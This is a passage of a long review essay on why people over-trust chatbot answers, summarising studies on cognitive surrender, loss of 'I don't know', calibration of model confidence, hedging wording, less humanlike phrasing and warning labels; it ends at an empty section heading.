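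People can also give up on a good chatbot because its mistakes are strange. If you ask which car seat to buy, a chatbot might tell you where to install one, which is a mistake a person might make, or it might recommend a baby food, which a person wouldn't do. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents real errors by Dewey, a parenting chatbot that usually gives useful answers. Of those who saw the more understandable errors, 49% chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 39% of those who saw stranger but equally useless ones. About 15 people in the first group (3.3%) and 6 in the second (1.3%) went on to use the chatbot.

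*How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) found something similar when people rated a train safety system. Raters took off about 12 more points when it missed people a human would easily have spotted.

But an experiment with more at stake for participants found little sign of this. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 Americans a tool that drew diagrams and failed on one, three or five tasks out of ten. It failed on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, which would earn them 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. Bids averaged 23 cents after failures on simple diagrams and 25 cents after failures on complex ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

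People bid less when the tool had failed more often, averaging 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. They had learned from its record, though not enough. Its success rate was 44% lower with five failures than with one, but bids were only 22% lower.

Perhaps people rely on difficulty mainly when they have little other evidence. Anthis and colleagues' participants saw ten results in order of difficulty and then a summary, so even an odd pattern was easy to spot. A chatbot's users see its errors one at a time, weeks apart and on unrelated subjects. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's different abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't.

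### Expecting a model to choose as you would

Users also ask chatbots what to do, so they need some idea of what a model would choose. For *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) had 300 Americans make decisions about money in January 2025 and then predict what GPT-4o would choose for a busy user.

| Out of 100 tokens | People's own choice | Their prediction for GPT-4o | GPT-4o's choice |
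|---|---|---|---|
| Given to a stranger | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| Staked on a risky bet | 32 | 36 | 12 |

In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Participants also projected their own tastes onto GPT-4o, so those who gave away more tokens tended to expect it to give away more. In a follow-up with 300 new participants, people projected their choices onto other people to about the same degree.

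Experience with language models didn't seem to help. Participants who had used them more projected their own choices onto GPT-4o about as much as the others did, and were no better at predicting what it would choose. A user could believe for years that a chatbot shares their attitude to risk, because its advice rarely comes with a way to compare its attitude with their own.

He and colleagues also show mathematically that improving a model can hurt people who overestimate how well it matches their preferences. These people make their own decisions while the model is poor enough, but once it improves a little, they start letting it decide, even though it still chooses worse than they would.

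### Are current models still uneven?

ChatGPT 3.5 and Llama 2 are very old now, and a newer model would probably get right the sum that Llama 2 got wrong. Newer models are still uneven, but on different tasks. Claude did poorly on voting questions in October 2026, a month after a Claude model set a record score on expert questions.

In 2026 researchers asked GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash about minor visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The models were often right, but all three failed to name the vehicle that Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*. Someone who had just watched both films might find the two questions equally easy.

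A user who worked out where the models of 2024 went wrong would have to work it out again for newer models. For example, someone who remembers that chatbots were bad at arithmetic may now distrust correct answers.

### When people stop saying "I don't know"

The film questions come from *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, the research that Constantin described. In it, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) report five experiments with 3,132 participants. Participants answered six questions about films and could always decline. The advice came from Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers chose questions that this model almost always got wrong, so that following its advice couldn't count as sensible delegation.

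In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, while "I don't know" cost nothing. In two of these experiments people could ask for the AI's answer, and in the third it appeared automatically.

| | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On request, no payment | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
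| On request, payment | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| On request, no payment (repeat) | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| On request, payment with reminders (repeat) | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Automatic, no payment | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Automatic, payment with reminders | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

The share of right answers fell by more than half wherever there was no payment. Some people must have given the AI's answer instead of one they knew or could have guessed, because if the AI had only filled gaps in people's knowledge, they would have given more wrong answers but just as many right ones.

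Paying people for accuracy helped a little. They asked for advice less often (4.9 times out of six instead of 5.4 in the first of these experiments) and gave more right answers. But they still almost never declined to answer, even though declining would have cost them nothing. On average, they lost about 6 cents per question with AI advice and about 1 cent without it.

Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers how confident people need to be before they respond. A simpler explanation that also fits their figures is that this threshold may have stayed the same while people's estimate of the AI's accuracy was far too high. With these payments, answering is worthwhile if you are more than 50% sure. In the experiment that measured confidence, it averaged 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it when there was no payment. With payment, it averaged 38 without AI and 74 with it,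 and people who are 74% sure should answer.

That estimate is understandable from somebody who has seen chatbots answer many questions about films. They are generalising from plots and actors to the colour of a turtle, which is the kind of inference Vafa and colleagues describe. Since newer models often got most of these questions right, the same confidence would be less misplaced today. The usual objection to planted errors also applies, because Marcoccia and colleagues didn't test whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the advice is usually right.

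### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people seven puzzles, each designed to have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult GPT-4o, which had hidden instructions to give either the right answer or the tempting one, with a short explanation.

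In the first of three experiments, 359 people worked on puzzles in a laboratory, some with access to a chatbot. Those without it solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with it solved 71.0% when its answer was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. They consulted it on about half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. They were also more confident than people without it (77% against 65%).

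Shaw and Nave use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. They distinguish it from deliberately handing over a task, as one does with a calculator. Across all three of their experiments, with 1,372 people, when participants consulted the chatbot and it gave a wrong answer, they gave the same answer 73% of the time, which Shaw and Nave count as surrender.

That count overstates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to think of themselves, and people without it got more than half of the puzzles wrong. Someone who had already decided on 10 cents and then saw the chatbot agree would count as having surrendered. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm the wrong answers did.

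Although the chatbot was wrong about half the time, people with access to it solved about 51% of the puzzles, slightly more than people without it. If they had behaved the same way with a chatbot of different accuracy, access would have helped as long as the chatbot was right more than 36% of the time. Few chatbots are less accurate than that on anything people commonly ask them.

Shaw and Nave regard AI as a third system of thought alongside intuition and deliberation, and Wharton Executive Education (2026) describes it as just as influential as the other two in today's decisions. A third system isn't needed to explain the experiments, which fit the older idea that people save effort by accepting an answer from a source they expect to be right.

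In the third experiment, 238 of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery ticket for each right answer and learned immediately whether they were right.

| When people consulted the chatbot | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Followed its right answers | 88% | 92% |
| Rejected its wrong answers | 20% | 42% |

With payment and feedback, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious. Averaging the two figures in each column gives an AUC of 0.54 without these incentives and 0.67 with them. That is a large improvement compared with the figures of about 0.60 in other experiments, although people still followed most of the wrong answers.

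The improvement may have had little to do with learning about the chatbot. Payment and feedback also raised accuracy from 42% to 64% on a puzzle that everyone attempted without it. People were apparently thinking harder, which gave them an answer of their own to compare with the chatbot's. That helps with a puzzle about a bat and a ball, but not with a question about what Monica drives, which reasoning alone can't answer. This may explain why payment did less for Marcoccia and colleagues' participants, who also received no feedback.

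A 30-second limit lowered accuracy from 47% to 33% when people solved puzzles without the chatbot. When they had the chatbot, the limit lowered accuracy by a similar amount whether the chatbot was right or wrong, and it didn't clearly make people follow more of its wrong answers. Under the limit, people with an accurate chatbot still did much better than people working alone.

### Are sophisticated users safer?

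Maynard speculates that sophisticated users may be more exposed to a chatbot's influence. They use it more, they may be too sure that they would notice a problem, and they may think along with it instead of judging its answers from a distance. They may be better at finding reasons for a conclusion it has led them to. Maynard cites work by Dan Kahan and colleagues in which people who were better with numbers disagreed more along political lines, because they used their skill to defend what they already believed.

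Shaw and Nave's results partly contradict this. People who did better on a short intelligence test followed the chatbot's wrong answers less often. People who enjoyed thinking hard were also less affected by whether the chatbot was right, and in the laboratory they consulted it less. Trusting AI made people most vulnerable.

However, the puzzles can't test the argument about exposure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot gets 10% of answers wrong. An analyst who asks it 50 questions a day and accepts 40% of the errors accepts two errors a day. A casual user who asks five questions a day and accepts 80% of the errors accepts two every five days. Sophisticated users can therefore be less likely to accept any given error but still accept more errors in total, because they ask more questions.

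Knowing a subject well should make errors easier to spot, as Maynard accepts. But professionals also need to know where the tool fails, and they often don't. Dreyfuss and Raux cite a study by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which highly trained consultants became less productive with GPT-4 when they misjudged whether it could do a task. They also cite work by Agarwal and colleagues in which good AI predictions didn't make radiologists more accurate, because the radiologists gave them the wrong weight, which could mean trusting them too little or too much.

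Relying on a tool may also weaken the skill needed to check it. Shaw and Nave cite research by Budzyń and colleagues suggesting that doctors who repeatedly defer to an AI during endoscopies can become worse at diagnosis without it. Neither this AI nor the one the radiologists used was a chatbot, so these studies are only indirect evidence about readers of polished prose.

Knowing about AI seems to improve people's performance but also make them more overconfident. *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026) asked people to judge AI-generated videos. Those who used AI more, or rated their own AI literacy higher, did better but were also more overconfident. The link with overconfidence was stronger for self-rated literacy (0.26 to 0.48 standard deviations, depending on the measure) than for use (0.11 to 0.16).

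Part of the link with literacy may be circular, because people who overrate themselves will probably overrate their AI literacy too. Videos also give different clues from text. Still, the result gives some support to Maynard's suggestion that sophisticated users are too confident in their ability to spot problems, though not to the idea that they are worse at spotting them. Lessons in AI literacy have had mixed results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports one that improved how students used a language model, but it also cites a short one that didn't reduce their reliance on ChatGPT's wrong recommendations.

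People may not know how much they rely on AI. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), almost nobody said they would use AI to find another word for "enjoy", but 54% of those given the task did. More than 21% used it to work out what day it will be two days after Monday. People who believe they use a chatbot only for hard questions have no reason to wonder whether they check its answers to easy ones.

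### Why practice teaches so little

Learning from experience requires finding out which answers were wrong, and users often don't. If a chatbot errs on a share $p$ of questions and a user notices a share $q$ of its errors, the error rate the user sees is

$$p_{\text{seen}}=p\times q$$

If a chatbot is wrong 10% of the time and a user notices one error in five, the chatbot appears to be wrong only 2% of the time. More use doesn't correct this. A user who might still doubt the 2% figure after 50 answers will be almost certain of it after 5,000, even though it is five times too low.

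The errors that users notice are also a poor sample of the errors a chatbot makes. A nurse will catch a wrong dose more easily than a wrong date in Roman history, and so may conclude that the chatbot is weaker on medicine than on history, even if the reverse is true.

Shaw and Nave's first experiment shows how little people pick up without feedback. The researchers randomly chose which of the chatbot's answers would be wrong, so some people received more wrong answers than others. Those who received more weren't significantly less confident.

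People do learn from experience, but mostly about how good a tool is overall, and only when they can see the results. Anthis and colleagues' participants bid less after seeing more failures, as people did in the earlier work on algorithm aversion. There is much less evidence that people learn where a model fails. Even with feedback after every round, nearly half of those who dealt with Dreyfuss and Raux's humanlike AI didn't end up with the best policy. Judging real models is harder, because there are more than two types of question and the models keep changing. Some studies suggest that habitual use makes the problem worse. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) reports small to moderate declines in how accurately people judge their own thinking when they routinely hand work to AI, though heavy users may already have differed from other people.

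Users probably learn fastest when a mistake soon has a visible effect. A programmer whose code crashes finds out within seconds that the chatbot was wrong. A tenant who accepts the wrong notice period may not find out until the landlord's lawyer writes, and a reader who accepts the wrong date for a battle will probably never find out.

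## Changing how the model speaks

Users can't learn when to doubt a chatbot if they never find out which answers were wrong, but its developer may be able to help them. If the chatbot hedged its doubtful answers but not its solid ones, its wording would help readers tell them apart, as wording does to some extent when people talk to one another. Developers could match hedges to the model's confidence, train the model to speak according to what it knows, or remove wording that makes it sound like a person.

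Each method should make readers trust wrong answers less without reducing their trust in right ones. If a chatbot misspelled every other word, people would probably follow fewer of its wrong answers, but also fewer of its right ones.

### Turning confidence into words

To match hedges to confidence, a developer first needs to estimate how likely each answer is to be right. The developer can use the model's own probabilities, ask the model how sure it is, or ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. If the model names Tarawa as the capital of Kiribati in seven attempts out of ten, the estimate is 70%. Counting agreement fails when the model has learned a common misconception and repeats it every time. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) adds that repeating questions takes extra computing, and that a model's statements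 about its own confidence may be a learned way of talking that doesn't reflect its internal uncertainty.

The developer then needs a rule for turning the estimate into words. The chatbot might use no hedge above 80%, "probably" between 50% and 80%, and "I'm not sure, but" below 50%. This works only if readers take the phrases to mean roughly what the developer intended, and they may not. A "likely" delay on a commuter line may sound more probable than a "likely" earthquake. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review of how people and models express doubt, argues that most recent research on language models overlooks the subtleties of how people communicate uncertainty.

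Small changes in wording can greatly affect how much people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues measured how often people relied on answers that began with different phrases. People relied on "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, "I'm pretty sure it's" 52%, "I'm pretty certain it's" 80% and "I am certain it's" 96%. Few English speakers could explain the difference between "pretty sure" and "pretty certain", yet people relied on the second about 1.5 times as often. A percentage would be less ambiguous, but *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* warns that users may trust a precise number too much even when it is accurate on average.

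A hedge can't carry more information than the estimate behind it, even if readers understand it perfectly. So the matched wording that Steyvers and colleagues simulated helped readers tell right answers from wrong ones, but only as far as the model's own probabilities allowed.

A cautious developer might be tempted to have the chatbot hedge everything, but this makes the hedge worthless. Suppose that 80 out of 100 answers are right. One chatbot hedges 8 of the right answers and 12 of the wrong ones, while another hedges all 100:

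$$\text{Hedges some:}\quad P(\text{right}\mid\text{hedged})=\tfrac{8}{20}=40\%,\qquad P(\text{right}\mid\text{not hedged})=\tfrac{72}{80}=90\%$$

$$\text{Hedges all:}\quad P(\text{right}\mid\text{hedged})=\tfrac{80}{100}=80\%$$

A reader with time to check 20 answers can look up the first chatbot's hedged answers and find 12 of its 20 errors. With the second chatbot, the same reader will find about four. Something similar may explain why the bilingual participants in Rathi and colleagues' study gave less weight to hedges in Japanese, whose speakers routinely hedge.

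### A search engine that wasn't sure

The best evidence on how hedges affect users comes from Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*. They asked 404 Americans eight difficult yes-or-no questions about medicine. Most participants saw answers attributed to a fictional AI search engine. The researchers had taken these answers from Microsoft's Copilot, and half were wrong. Participants could also look things up.

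One group saw AI answers without hedges. In a second group, half the answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". A third group saw impersonal hedges, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like", on half the answers. The fourth group had no AI.

| What participants saw | Questions they got right when the AI was right | Questions they got right when the AI was wrong |
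|---|---|---|
| Plain answers | 89% | 33% |
| Impersonal hedges on half the answers | 89% | 40% |
| First-person hedges on half the answers | 90% | 48% |
| No AI | 78% | 65% |

People agreed with 81% of the AI's answers in the plain group, 78% in the impersonal group and 75% in the first-person group. Their overall accuracy was 64%, 68% and 73% respectively. Only the first-person hedges had statistically significant effects on agreement and accuracy. As the table shows, participants followed fewer of the AI's wrong answers but no fewer of its right ones.

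This is surprising because Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so they gave no information about which answers were right. The hedges probably helped by prompting people to check. In the first-person group, participants said they had done their own internet search for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. A search can show whether an answer is right, so even a randomly placed hedge can help if it prompts one. Random hedges would probably have helped people much less if those people had no way to check.

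First-person hedges ("I'm not sure") and impersonal ones ("It's not clear") may also work differently. When the AI gave a wrong answer, people in the impersonal group got 33% of questions right if the answer had no hedge, the same as in the plain group, and 48% if it had one. In the first-person group, the figures were 44% and 52%. The first-person hedge seems to have made people warier of the whole system, and the impersonal hedge warier of the answer it came with. The impersonal hedge also lowered accuracy more when the AI was right, from 95% to 83%.

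Kim and colleagues emphasise that first-person hedges had the stronger overall effect. But if hedges matched the model's confidence, a developer would want users to doubt only the hedged answers, and impersonal wording might work better for that. The groups had only about 90 people each and the researchers hadn't planned this breakdown, so someone should test impersonal wording with matched hedges.

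People without the AI did best, at 74%. This is little evidence of whether chatbots are useful, since few current ones are wrong half the time, but it shows that hedges removed only part of the harm from the wrong answers.

### Do users want a chatbot that hedges?

Some people object that users don't want to hear doubt. When Kim and colleagues asked participants to rate their willingness to use the system on a five-point scale, the average was 2.91 for answers with first-person hedges and 3.25 for plain answers. One participant found the system too "non-committal" to trust. Ibrahim and colleagues report that human raters often prefer confident answers whether or not they are correct, so preference training can discourage hedging even before any user complains. A company that makes its chatbot hedge may also lose customers to one that doesn't.

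There are good replies to the objection that hedging puts people off. Kim and colleagues' system hedged half of its answers, and an accurate chatbot whose hedges matched its uncertainty would hedge much less often. People were also no less willing to use the system when its hedges were impersonal (3.36) than when it gave plain answers. A small study at Aalborg University in Denmark found that confidence can put people off too.

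Witten (2025), in *AAU Research*, describes a study in which three graduate students, Cecilie Ellegaard Jacobsen, Emma Holtegaard Hansen and Tania Argot, had 24 people ask a chatbot 20 yes-or-no questions on subjects such as music, health and physics. In its four styles, the chatbot sounded either confident or uncertain and called itself either "I" or "the system". Participants could also see Google's top search result. When the chatbot sounded confident, they generally found its answers more credible, thought it more competent and chose it more often as their main source. But some became sceptical when it sounded too sure, especially if it couldn't back up its answer. "If it was too assertive, I lost trust immediately," one said. The study is too small to tell how common that reaction is, and Witten doesn't report whether trust fell more for wrong answers than for right ones.

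A subtler objection is that a hedge can win trust. Some of the Aalborg participants thought the chatbot seemed more honest and humble when it was unsure. Rathi and colleagues cite work by Zhengtao Xu, Tianqi Song and Yi-Chieh Lee in which medium uncertainty increased trust. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a large experiment on ways of showing a model's uncertainty. People agreed with the AI more overall when the display marked uncertainty word by word, and the marks apparently didn't help them detect errors. When it marked uncertainty about the relations stated in an answer, people clicked fewer links and searched the web less, perhaps because they relied on the marks instead of checking. Kim and colleagues point out that someone spreading false claims could add hedges to make them more persuasive.

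But trusting a speaker is different from trusting everything the speaker says. If a friend tells you they aren't sure whether a restaurant is open on Mondays, you may think better of the friend and still ring the restaurant. If a chatbot's hedges match its confidence, its unhedged answers are more reliable and deserve any extra trust they get from the hedging, but if the hedges are random or for show, that extra trust is a mistake. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, hedges didn't clearly change how trustworthy people found the system, but they still lowered agreement with its answers. So the objection is a strong reason for developers to check that hedged answers are wrong more often than others, but not a reason to avoid hedging.

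### Training with a simulated listener

Raters' liking for confidence matters less if developers train a model on something other than raters' preferences. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, trained models on whether a listener would believe the right answers and disbelieve the wrong ones. LACIE stands for "listener-aware calibration for implicit and explicit confidence", and it works in four steps:

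1. A language model, the "speaker", answers each of 10,000 trivia questions ten times, with instructions to express how confident it is.
2. Software removes the answer itself from each reply. "I'm sure it was December" becomes "I'm sure it was", followed by a blank.
3. A second language model, the "listener", estimates how likely it would be to accept the answer. It can't see the answer, so it has to go mainly by how the reply sounds. Anything above 66% counts as acceptance.
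4. The researchers check which answers were right and rank the speaker's replies to each question.

Right answers that the listener accepts and wrong answers that it rejects tie for the highest rank. Right answers that it rejects come next. Wrong answers that it accepts come last, whereas ordinary preference training may score a wrong answer quite well if its tone is convincing. This ranking gives about 14,000 pairs of a better and a worse reply, and further training on them makes the speaker more likely to produce the better kind.

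Training Mistral-7B, a small model, with a simulated listener raised the listener's AUC from 0.54 to 0.74. Training that rewarded correct answers but ignored the listener raised it only to 0.58. Rewarding correct answers alone evidently does little to make a model's tone informative.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues then asked five people to accept or reject answers to 100 trivia questions, telling them the answers came from a teammate. They left out questions that people already knew the answer to.

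| | Original model | After LACIE training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers that people accepted | 31 of 37 (84%) | 30 of 37 (81%) |
| Wrong answers that people accepted | 32 of 42 (76%) | 17 of 41 (41%) |

Trust in wrong answers fell by almost half, while trust in right answers hardly changed. The AUC, calculated as before by averaging the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected, was 0.54 for the original model and 0.70 for the trained one. Readers in most of the earlier experiments scored about 0.60.

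Five people is a small sample, though, and Mistral-7B is now very old. Some of the wrong answers were probably also easy to reject because they were refusals, such as "I'm not familiar with her work". In the automatic test, the trained model gave no answer to about 25% of questions, compared with 1% for the original. *Linguistic Calibration of Longform Generations* (2024) argues that hedged answers serve readers better than refusals because they give readers plausible claims to consider.

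After training, the model gave more details and sounded more authoritative when it was right, and it hedged more when it was wrong. When asked which month Pearl Harbor was attacked, the original model answered December and claimed to remember reading about it in school. The trained model gave the same answer, put its confidence at 100% and gave as its reason "Pearl Harbor. Duh." Stengel-Eskin and colleagues admit that users may not enjoy that tone. But the example suggests that developers can stop polish from misleading people without removing it, as long as the model uses it more often with right answers.

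Ranking the replies requires knowing the correct answers, so this kind of training works best on subjects like trivia. The habits partly carried over to a test built around common misconceptions, where truthful answers rose from 27% to 55% but informative ones fell from 99% to 90%.

### Rewarding an accurate number

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) describes a later method that doesn't use a listener. The model works through a question, gives an answer, and states a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. Its reward combines a point for a right answer with a penalty based on the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome:

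$$R=c-(q-c)^2$$

Here $c$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the average reward works out as

$$E[R]=p^2-(q-p)^2$$

The second term disappears when $q=p$, so the average reward is highest when the model states its true chance of being right. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, the average reward is 0.49 if the stated confidence is 70% and 0.40 if it is 100%. A reward for correctness alone would average 0.70 in both cases, so overstating confidence would not reduce it.

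This reward favors answers that are more likely to be right. The model could avoid any penalty by giving answers that are sure to be wrong and stating zero confidence, but its reward would then be zero. The highest expected reward for an answer is $p^2$, which rises with the answer's chance $p$ of being right.

*Finetuning Language Models to Emit Linguistic Expressions of Uncertainty* takes a simpler approach and trains models on example answers with added expressions of uncertainty. Both methods aim to make the model state its confidence accurately, but neither controls how readers interpret what it says. LACIE does account for the reader's interpretation, at least to the extent that its simulated listener resembles a real one.

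### Do leading models express uncertainty reliably?

Tests from 2026 suggest that some models can state their confidence accurately on some tasks, but users can't count on it. *ConfidenceBench* scored 15 models on how well their stated confidence matched their results over 200 questions. Two did better than the human tester, but several did worse than a baseline that guessed at random with suitably low confidence. Larger models and more reasoning generally helped, but newer models weren't always better.

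In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence of 90% or more in nearly all its answers, so its confidence did little to show which ones to check. Its stated confidence in those answers averaged about 98%, but only about 82% of them were right. Claude Fable 5 varied its stated confidence more. It was close to calibrated in the easier condition and mildly overconfident when the evidence it needed was buried in other material.

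A model's estimates can also be useful even when it is overconfident. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving. It greatly overestimated its chances, but it tended to give higher probabilities to the conjectures it went on to resolve. Like Ben in the earlier example, it had poor calibration but some discrimination, so a mathematician could lower all its estimates and still use them to decide which problems to give it first.

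On some tasks, a model's stated confidence doesn't help people judge its answers. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, which had models work out an author's age, stated confidence was either uninformative or higher on worse answers for five of six models. A company that sent only the low-confidence answers to a human reviewer could end up checking the better ones. The study also suggests that prompting can bring out calibration a model already has, but can't create it.

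Most of these tests asked models to state their confidence, but users usually don't ask for this. Someone who asks an ordinary question may therefore get an answer without a warning, even from a model that could have given a useful one.

### Making the model sound less human

A developer can also leave the model's expressed confidence unchanged and remove language that makes it sound human, such as "I", claims to have feelings, and flattery. *Dehumanizing Machines* (Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 20 papers, 11 of which proposed ways to make a system's output less humanlike. Only five of the 11 tested whether their proposals made people see the system as less human. Those tests don't show whether people followed fewer wrong answers.

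To collect more ideas, Cheng and colleagues asked 350 Americans to rewrite chatbot replies so that they sounded less human. They combined the results with the earlier proposals and listed 28 kinds of change, including removing apologies, compliments, advice and follow-up questions. Some rewrites didn't work well. One participant changed a chatbot's claim to have been a teenager from 2008 to 2012 into a claim to have been "a young AI" in those years. The researchers offer the list as a starting point for experiments and didn't test how the changes affect readers.

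The most popular proposal is to remove "I" from the model's responses. The Common Reader's essay *The Simple Change Tech Bros Refuse to Make* argues for it. ChatGPT had generated a defense of the pronoun with clumsy alternatives such as "This language model cannot answer that", and the essay suggests "Not an answerable question here" instead. The change is easy to make, but the evidence for it is weak. *Believing Anthropomorphism* found that "I" raised ratings of accuracy in only one context. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people rated the system about equally humanlike whether its hedges used "I" or not.

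The best-tested method changes the whole tone. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HumT DumT*, measure how humanlike a text is by having GPT-2, an early language model, compare how probable it is after "He said" or "She said" with how probable it is after "It said":

$$T(s)=\log\frac{P(\text{“he said” or “she said”}+s)}{P(\text{“it said”}+s)}$$

"Hello!" scores above zero on a measure of how humanlike text is, because people say hello, while a string of computer code scores below zero. The researchers scored more than 400,000 examples from datasets recording which of two replies people preferred, and found that people tended to prefer the less humanlike one. In a user study, people felt that pleasantries such as "happy to help" made replies longer and less informative. The researchers then trained a model to produce lower-scoring replies without reducing its performance.

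This is a good answer to the worry that users would reject a less humanlike chatbot, but it doesn't show whether they would believe fewer of its errors. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky measured what people preferred, not what they relied on, and none of these studies compared how often people accepted right and wrong answers before and after the change. Less humanlike wording could therefore lower trust only in wrong answers, in all answers or in none.

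The case for removing warmth and flattery is somewhat stronger, because the models that researchers retrained to be warm made more errors. More accurate answers could help readers even if they got no better at spotting mistakes.

Removing humanlike wording can also remove hedges. Participants in *Dehumanizing Machines* often deleted "maybe" and "I think" because they saw doubt as a sign of a mind. Even "Confidence: 100%" seemed human to some. Participants also saw making mistakes as a human trait, so a reply without any human traits may seem to come from something that doesn't make mistakes.

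In an example from *HumT DumT*, a humanlike chatbot asked for the capital of Malawi replies "Maybe it's Lilongwe?", while a less humanlike one replies "The capital of Malawi is Lilongwe." The second reply is better if the model is sure, but if it isn't, replacing the first with the second removes the only warning and leaves a plain statement, the kind of reply people rely on most. A developer who removes "I think" therefore needs to express the model's doubt another way. "It's not clear, but" is a reasonable candidate, since in Kim and colleagues' experiment it made people warier of the answer but no less willing to use the system.

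## Warnings, sources, checks and training for users

Developers can also add a warning, links to sources or a fact-checking button without changing the chatbot's wording, and users can learn to read its answers differently. As with changes in wording, a good remedy reduces people's reliance on wrong answers more than their reliance on right ones. Ibrahim and colleagues call the goal appropriate reliance, which means following the AI when its advice helps and your own judgement when it doesn't.

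How selective a remedy needs to be depends on how often the chatbot is right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a remedy lowers the share of wrong answers people accept by 20 percentage points and the share of right ones by 5. In an experiment with 50 wrong answers and 50 right ones, it prevents 10 errors and costs 2.5 right answers. With a chatbot that gets 90 answers out of 100 right, it prevents only 2 errors and costs 4.5 right answers. If $p$ is the share of answers that are right, $w$ the drop in acceptance of wrong answers and $r$ the drop for right ones, the remedy prevents more errors than it costs right answers only when

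$$(1-p)\,w>p\,r$$

Accepting a wrong answer can do far more harm than rejecting a right one, and someone who rejects a right answer may look up the answer elsewhere. But most experiments on these remedies make at least half the answers wrong, so any remedy that works by making people warier looks more effective than it would if fewer answers were wrong.

### Warnings

Chatbots often display a warning that they can make mistakes. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) tested a warning based on the one ChatGPT used in 2023, which said that responses "may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". They had GPT-3.5 answer general questions correctly and then rewrite each answer with a small or a large invention. For example, "white" became "pale violet hue" in the small invention and "a brilliant shade of neon green" in the large one. Each of 419 Americans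 rated the accuracy of 18 answers from 1 to 5, and about half saw the warning on every answer.

| Type of answer | Average rating without the warning | Average rating with it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| Small invention | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| Large invention | 2.56 | 2.30 |

The warning passes the test because it lowered belief in the made-up answers without changing belief in the correct ones. But its effects were small, and it didn't stop people from clicking "like" or "share" on false answers.

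The German team behind the sunscreen experiment tested a disclaimer in a study published in 2026. They showed 508 adults a chat about nanoparticles in sunscreen and told some of them beforehand that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and its information might be poor. The disclaimer did not significantly change how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found the information.

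These results conflict less than they seem to, because everything the German chatbot wrote was correct, and Nahar and colleagues' warning didn't change ratings of correct answers either. The German study found no clear sign that a disclaimer makes people distrust correct information, but it couldn't test whether a disclaimer helps them catch errors.

Another difference between the studies is that the Americans saw a warning about inaccuracy next to each of 18 answers, while the Germans read once about the chatbot's data sources. More than half of the Germans failed a question about whether they had received that information. But excluding those who failed didn't change the result, so inattention isn't the whole explanation.

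A warning that appears on every answer can't indicate which answers are wrong. It probably works by making people read more carefully, in which case it should help most with errors that are easy to see. Nahar and colleagues' results fit this. With the warning, the share of large inventions that people rated as inaccurate rose from 48% to 57%, and the share of small ones rose from 25% to 32%. People still missed about two thirds of the small inventions, and a real chatbot's errors are probably more like the small inventions than the large ones.

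Warnings may also fail to make people check what they read. In *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search*, Knor, Reiss and colleagues (2026) showed 1,417 Germans AI answers about the 2024 European elections and asked which they would verify. A disclaimer didn't make people significantly more likely to choose to verify an answer. The answer's content and whether the reader already doubted it mattered more.

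### Explanations and sources

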